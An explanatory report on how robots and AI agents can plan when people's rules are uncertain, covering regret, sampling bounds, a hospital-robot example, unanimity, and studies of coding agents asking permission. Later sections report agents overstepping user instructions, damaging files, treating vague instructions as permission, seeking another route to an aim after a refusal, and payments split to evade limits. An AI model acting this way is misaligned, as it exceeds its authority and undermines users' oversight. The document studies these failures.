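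The answer is exact if the uncertainty about each action is independent of the others. They are not independent when one unknown fact, such as a manager's rule, affects the whole journey. The planner then has to assume that the true model could change after every n steps, so the result is an upper bound on the regret. Doubling n never raises the bound, but the computation can grow exponentially with n.

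Rigter and colleagues tested their method on choosing medical treatments, crossing a disaster area with swamps and obstacles in unknown places, and steering an underwater glider through uncertain currents. They planned with 12 or 15 possible models per problem. Their method generally had a significantly lower maximum regret than the alternatives, including worst-case planning. The exception was a program that finds the best policy without memory, which also did well but was slow and found no solution to the medical problems within ten minutes. With a larger n, the method did better than this program because the method's policies could use some memory.

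The paper then checks the policies on 100 new models per problem. The method still performed well on the medical and disaster problems, but its lead over the other methods was less clear on the glider problem. The paper scales each regret by the worst method's regret, so the results rank the methods but don't give the gap in hours or money.

Minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each model is, which can matter a lot once violations carry a penalty. Suppose the penalty for breaking the manager's rule is 6.5 minutes. The corridor then has the lowest maximum regret of the four routes, 5.5 minutes, even though it has a 60% chance of being forbidden. Minimising average regret instead selects the quiet-room route, which has only a 10% chance of breaking the rule.

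### Sampling the models

When there are too many models to check, a planner can draw a random sample and find the cheapest plan that satisfies every model in it. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) defines the plan's risk as the probability that it violates a newly drawn model, so its coverage by probability is 1 minus the risk. In an illustration from *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023), a solution satisfies all five sampled constraints but still has a risk of 20%.

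The required sample size depends on how many plans the planner can choose from. A plan with a risk above ε satisfies N independently drawn models with a probability of less than (1 − ε)^N. If there are M possible plans, the probability that the planner ends up with one that is too risky is at most

M × (1 − ε)^N

To be 95% confident that the risk is at most 10%, a designer needs 29 models if there is only one plan to check. If the planner chooses from a million plans, 160 models are enough.

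This formula doesn't work when the plan contains quantities that can take any value, such as departure times, because M is then infinite. For convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) uses a theorem that depends on d, the number of quantities to choose. The probability that the risk exceeds ε is at most

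Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i models from N. A schedule with five adjustable times needs 89 sampled models for the same 10% risk and 95% confidence.

These bounds hold for any probabilities of the models, so nobody has to know those probabilities. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, also calculates a bound after the planner has found its solution, without further samples. To do this, it counts the models in the smallest set of sampled models that would have led to the same solution.

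The planner may also discard a few of the sampled models to find a cheaper plan. A designer checking a single plan can allow it to violate one model, but then needs 46 models instead of 29. The difference between the plan costs with and without the discarded models estimates the extra cost of satisfying those models too.

If each model comes from an interview, 160 models require 160 interviews, and the estimate of execution cost doesn't include that work. The sample also has to be representative, because interviews with only day staff may miss rules that matter only at night. If the models describe real people, a 10% risk may mean that the robot breaks a rule for one person in ten.

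### Certifying a plan on a second sample

Another way to check a plan is to test it on models that weren't used to choose it, because a plan that looks best on one sample usually does so partly by luck. In Dev and colleagues' trip planner, the models are 2,000 price scenarios, and a plan may go over budget in at most 10% of cases. When the planner released plans without a second test, 352 of 1,584 (22%) failed an independent check on 100,000 new scenarios. The failure rate was 81% among plans whose estimated cost was within 0.5% of the limit and zero among those more than 2% below it.

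The researchers then tested each plan on 2,000 fresh scenarios before releasing it. To be 95% confident that a plan's true risk of going over budget was at most 10%, they accepted it only if it went over budget in at most 177 scenarios (8.85%). All the released plans passed the independent check, and the system still found a plan for the same share of requests. Most rejected plans had a slightly cheaper replacement, so the extra safety reduced choice only a little.

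If a plan fails and the planner picks another that passes on the same scenarios, the second sample has also been used to select the plan. The 95% guarantee then holds for each plan tested, but not for the plan released. This happened often, as certification changed 57% of the released plans. None of them failed the independent check, and the highest risk was 9.4%. But in artificial problems with many more candidates, up to 8% of the certified plans failed, all by small amounts.

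Dev and colleagues found that a 1% safety margin removed these failures, and noted that a second fresh sample would restore the exact guarantee. But if three bad plans in a row are each given a fresh test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 14%, so a designer who expects several rounds should make each test stricter.

The same problem affected language models that planned the trips themselves. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon could check their plans on the planner's original sample, but between 18% and 30% of the plans they released exceeded the money limit. An automatic verifier that used the same sample reduced that share by at most two percentage points. Testing the plans on fresh scenarios removed the overruns but left a valid plan for only 32% to 41% of the requests that had one, because so many plans were just below the limit.

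Fresh samples from a wrong model cannot correct it. When the researchers made prices vary 25% more widely than their model assumed, only 0.7% of the certified plans stayed within the permitted risk. A robot's designer has the same problem if the model set omits what people really want. Drawing more models from that set never produces the missing one, so the estimated cost gap doesn't include the cost of satisfying it.

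## When the fully compliant plan should be the default

A designer who has estimated the cost gap still has to decide whether full coverage is worth the extra cost. A robot also needs a default, the kind of plan it follows when nobody has assessed the particular job. No single default suits all the systems in the earlier sections, because their stakeholder models describe different things.

### How the cases differ

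| System | What a model describes | Does a partial-coverage plan break someone's constraint? | Does asking help? | Who pays for caution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | what the user permits | possibly | yes | the user |
| Oil-spilling truck | what others may want to do later | certainly, if the goals are real | only to learn which goals are real | the truck's owner |
| Tourist's planner | what the user believes and wants | possibly | yes, if the questions are specific | the user |
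| Robot with a doubtful gripper | what the robot's actions do | no, but the plan may fail | only if somebody knows the answer | whoever needs the job done |
| Robots and cars among people | what a person will do next | possibly | rarely in time, but watching helps | passengers and other road users |

The tourist does the extra walking and also bears the risk of missing the landmarks, so his planner can let him choose how cautious to be. The truck's owner pays for cleaning that benefits the animals, and will be tempted to set the coverage too low if given the choice, which is a reason to make full coverage the default. On the road, a cautious car protects the people it might hit but can hold up everyone behind it, and neither group chose the car's settings.

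### Break-even points for the hospital robot

In the first version of the hospital example, one manager has put one unknown place off limits. Let a violation cost h minutes, meaning that the hospital would accept a delay of up to h minutes to prevent one. A route's expected cost is its travel time plus h times the probability that it breaks the rule:

corridor: 4 + 0.6h

lift: 5 + 0.3h

quiet room: 6 + 0.1h

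outdoors: 10

When h is zero, the corridor is best. As h rises, the best route changes wherever two of these costs are equal:

4 + 0.6h = 5 + 0.3h, so 0.3h = 1 and h = 3.33

5 + 0.3h = 6 + 0.1h, so 0.2h = 1 and h = 5

6 + 0.1h = 10, so 0.1h = 4 and h = 40

If we measure how bad a violation is in minutes of delay, the corridor is best below 3.33, the lift from 3.33 to 5, the quiet room from 5 to 40, and the outdoor route above 40. If the robot cannot ask, satisfying every stakeholder model is worthwhile only when a violation is worse than a 40-minute delay.

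When the three rules belong to three people, the threshold falls from 40 minutes to the 6 minutes calculated earlier, because every indoor route is then certain to break a rule.

The robot could also ask the manager whether the corridor is off limits. As with the sign at the ward door, it then takes the lift if the answer is yes (probability 0.6) and the corridor if the answer is no (0.4). If the question costs c minutes, the expected cost is

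0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 + c = 4.6 + c

The robot breaks no rule in either case, so this is also full coverage. It beats the outdoor route when 4.6 + c is less than 10, which means when c is below 5.4. If violations are less serious, the question has to compete with a cheaper route:

| Cost of a violation, h | Best route without asking | Expected cost | Asking is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
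| 1 | corridor | 4.6 | 0 |
| 5 | lift or quiet room | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | quiet room | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| above 40 | outdoors | 10.0 | 5.4 |

These limits are for a single trip. The rule doesn't change between trips, so one answer applies to all of them. Over a hundred trips, asking is better than going outdoors even if the question takes almost 540 minutes.

With three people, the robot already has a record of the rules and can only ask for permission to break one. The manager's permission would save 6 minutes. If she would give it with probability p, asking is worthwhile when it takes less than 6p minutes.

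### Arguments for a full-coverage default

If the manager closed the corridor to protect patients with weak immune systems, an infection there could kill a patient, and a designer doesn't need an exact value of h to see that it is far above 40. That harm can't be reversed, whereas a robot that takes an unnecessary detour can take a shorter route the next day. This is a strong argument for covering every model of a severe harm, but a weak one for covering every preference, because a person who merely dislikes meeting robots suffers a small and temporary loss.

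Another argument for the fully compliant plan is that the probabilities may be wrong. If the quiet room is off limits with probability p, the outdoor route is better than the quiet-room route when h is above 4/p. That threshold is 40 if p is 0.1, but 20 if p is 0.2 and 400 if p is 0.01. Few hospitals could say which probability is right, and a full-coverage plan doesn't require one. However, the designer still has to choose which hypotheses go into the model set, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. A rough range for p may also be enough to choose a route. If p is between 0.05 and 0.2, the choice is in doubt only when h is between 20 and 80.

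Full coverage may also help people trust the robots. A family can leave a patient to sleep in the quiet room if robots never enter it, but not if they enter on one trip in ten. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can feel unsafe without ever doing harm, for instance because its user could not predict how it would respond to a command. But full coverage can also make a robot's behavior harder to predict. A nurse who sees the robot carry a blood sample out of the building, because of a rule that may not exist, will probably wonder whether it has broken down. A short explanation could reassure her, though it would take more of her time.

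The last argument applies only when the models describe real people. A partial-coverage plan then makes one person bear a loss for somebody else's convenience. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, describes the same problem in voting. Under majority rule, the minority has to accept decisions that it can't prevent and can't claim compensation for. Buchanan and Tullock call the resulting loss an external cost.

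Their answer is that the people who gain from a change can compensate the people who lose. Assuming that bargaining is free, a change that does more good than harm allows some compensation that everyone would accept, so a change that allows none isn't worth making. In the hospital, the corridor saves 6 minutes a trip, so the laboratory could offer the ward anything worth less to it than that time. The robot may then break the original rule, but only if the ward agrees. This works when the rule reflects a preference about noise, but a manager who closed the corridor for medical reasons should not sell exceptions.

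### Arguments against it

Delay also harms people. If the blood sample is urgent, each minute may be as bad as five ordinary ones, so the extra 4 minutes outdoors count as 20 and the threshold rises from 40 to 200. The stalled driverless cars in San Francisco showed that the people delayed may not be using the robot. A designer can add the patients' need for a quick result to the model set as another constraint. This treats both harms the same way, but there may then be no plan that satisfies every model.

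One implausible model can also lengthen the plan for everyone. The quiet-room hypothesis accounts for 4 of the outdoor route's 10 minutes. If its probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, a full-coverage plan would still take 10 minutes, but it would be worthwhile only if avoiding a violation were worth more than 4,000 minutes. Asking a question is better than ignoring the hypothesis, and the question doesn't have to be about the implausible model. The expected journey would be 5.8 minutes after asking about the quiet room, 4.7 after asking about the lift and 4.6 after asking about the corridor. The objection to implausible models also doesn't apply to a real person's constraint, even if only one patient in a thousand would want it.

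A more awkward problem is that the true model may be missing from the set. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense rules that a general-purpose robot should follow, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Language models could supply some of these rules, but not reliably. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), Zhang, Qu and colleagues gave 23 models planning tasks without saying which actions were dangerous. The best planner failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

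The same experiments measured how many more actions the safe plan took than the unsafe one. The difference was sometimes negative, as when the safe choice was to serve food that was already hot instead of reheating it. The language models were more likely to miss a danger when avoiding it took more extra actions. If they were used to draw up a model set, they might therefore most often leave out the constraints that add the most actions, and the estimated cost gap would be too low.

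Even a small chance of a missing model can undermine the case for full coverage. Let q be the probability that the manager's rule is really about the outdoor path, with the other three probabilities reduced in proportion. The outdoor route now costs 10 + qh, and the quiet room costs 6 + 0.1(1 − q)h. Outdoors is better when

(0.1 − 1.1q)h > 4

If q is 0.05, the threshold for h rises from 40 to about 89. If q is 1/11 or more, the outdoor route is never the better choice, however bad a violation is.

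The household robot partly avoids this problem, because treating every unknown feature as locked also keeps it from breaking rules that nobody thought to write down. But Zhang and colleagues' method still requires the robot's description of the house to include every relevant feature. For example, the robot cannot treat the cat as locked if the description doesn't mention it.

### Unanimity and vetoes

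Requiring a plan to satisfy every one of several real people gives each of them a veto. Buchanan and Tullock examine the cost of such a rule in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, an earlier chapter of the same book. They imagine someone choosing how many of a group's N members must agree before the group can act, without knowing which side of future decisions he or she will be on.

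As the number of votes required rises, each member of a group of N expects fewer decisions to go against them. The expected cost of those decisions, called the external cost, falls to zero only when all N must agree. The cost of reaching a decision rises with the number of votes required, and steeply near unanimity. If a decision needs seven votes out of ten, the group can replace a member who demands too much, but if it needs all ten, each member can hold out for the entire benefit. Buchanan and Tullock think bargaining costs in a large group might approach infinity if we count the value of agreements that people never reach. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it usually requires fewer than N votes.

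The hospital's layout determines how much power each of the three vetoes has. The robot needs only one person's permission to go indoors, so the three people compete. If the manager asks for too much, the robot can use the lift with the technician's permission and lose only one minute. If the only indoor route crossed all three people's areas, each could demand nearly the whole saving.

Vetoes also encourage people to exaggerate, because a person can gain full protection for a mild preference by calling it an absolute rule. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which studies how many questions it takes to find an option that everyone accepts, does not address such strategic answers. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) suggests caps and independent checks on what people say they have at stake.

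Buchanan and Tullock have two replies that also apply to robots. First, people can agree unanimously on a rule that doesn't require unanimity later. The residents of a building might all accept a robot that sometimes disturbs one of them, if each expects to gain more from quick deliveries than they lose from the disturbances. Second, Buchanan and Tullock make an exception for decisions that could severely harm someone, where they expect people to insist on near-unanimity. Their example is a change to zoning rules, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners.

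*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) explores a compromise in which a small group can block options in proportion to its size, while a group of nearly half the voters has the power of a majority. If three people chose among the hospital's four routes this way, each could block one. Among twenty people, nobody could block a route alone. This prevents one stubborn person from halting the robot, but it also removes protection for a lone patient who has a good reason to object.

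Some conflicts leave no neutral option. When the hospital locks its outside door at night, the robot breaks somebody's rule if it goes indoors and delays a patient's results if it stays put. A veto over the robot's movements doesn't help that patient. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) criticises Buchanan and Tullock, among others, and concludes that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. *The Axiom of Consent* accepts that institutions may have to settle for less, but objects to calling the result consent. A hospital could respect that objection by recording whose rule its robot broke, and why.

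### What happened when software agents asked for permission

Coding agents, which use language models to write software and run commands, provide the best recent evidence on asking first. Many of them ask the user's permission before acting. An agent that asked about every action and always got a considered answer would have full coverage, but it would take up the user's time.

Users approve almost all permission requests from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97% for its agent. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's agent, in a week when 13.4% of sessions began with all approvals turned off. These figures don't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

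Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to promote. Even so, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people get tired of reading.

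People catch more threats when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving commands. Players caught two thirds of the threats, but they knew it was a test, and about a third of the commands were threats, a much higher share than in ordinary work.

Many developers who check an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who were not, perhaps because the aware developers use agents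 more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency of use.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, people blocked about 68%.

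Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the requests that went too far. Overall they blocked about 40% of such actions, a smaller share than people with no standing rules blocked. Some of this group joined later and were not randomly assigned, so the rules may not explain the difference. The results still show that choosing "ask" can postpone a decision without making it more careful.

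Uninformative approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a script doesn't show what the script will do.

Developers have responded by asking users for permission less often. Anthropic made its automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Amazon's version, which users have to turn on, handled about 97% of the actions it reviewed without asking, blocked under 1% and sent about 2% to the user. Another approach is a sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission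 requests by 84%, but notes that the protection depends on correct setup.

An automated check is a guess about what the user would accept, so it covers only some cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, the check usually detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

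Users also lose some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that often the only alternative to frequent permission requests was an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over.

### Full coverage for severe harms only

A designer can require full coverage of severe constraints and weigh the rest. Suppose a corridor ban would be for infection control, with a 100-minute penalty for violating it, while a ban on the lift or the quiet room would be for convenience, with a 4-minute penalty. Including penalties, the expected times are 64 minutes for the corridor, 6.2 for the lift, 6.4 for the quiet room and 10 outdoors. The robot takes the lift, which complies with the possible corridor ban and has half the travel time of the outdoor route.

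Anthropic's agent has a similar division. Its check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and users who want to do that have to leave the automated mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

This default depends on someone judging severity correctly, and small violations can add up to a large one. In simulations from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the rules limited only single payments, and never when they also limited the total. Similarly, if a robot may enter the quiet room because one visit is a minor nuisance, the rules should also limit how many visits it makes.

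### Ask first

The hospital calculation assumed that the manager answers correctly. If she noticed a forbidden corridor only as often as Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command, she would stop the robot in 13.6% of the cases where she should. The probability of a violation would then be 0.6 × 0.864 = 0.52, compared with 0.1 for going through the quiet room without asking. Asking her is less likely to break the rule than the quiet-room route only if she catches more than five violations in six.

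That makes asking first a good default for rare, important questions and a poor one for routine steps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in about changes to critical or sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in about ambiguous instructions. What the agent asks about also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. They are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

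Approving a whole plan also avoids a problem that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes. After a refusal, agents look for another way to do the same thing, which is unwelcome if the user objected to the aim rather than the method. A manager who refuses the corridor because she wants no robots near her patients would also object to one arriving by the lift.

Asking less often doesn't help if the agent asks about the wrong things. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, one policy asked only about amounts and new payees. Attacks on it succeeded 31% of the time, mostly through actions it allowed without asking. The exact figure depends on an assumed rate of fatigue.

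### Act reversibly

An agent can also act without asking as long as somebody can undo the result. Claude Code edits files within a project freely because users can review the edits in version control, which records every change. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the answers about what would make developers grant more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should also show whether an action can be undone.

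Many physical harms don't fit this default. The household robot can close a door again but cannot bring back the cat, and the hospital robot cannot undo waking a patient. A mistake can also be reversed only if someone notices it. If correcting a violation takes 3 minutes, the corridor is the best of the hospital's routes, at 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 minutes. But if one violation in ten goes unnoticed and adds 100 minutes instead, a violation adds an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7 minutes, and the quiet room becomes the better choice.
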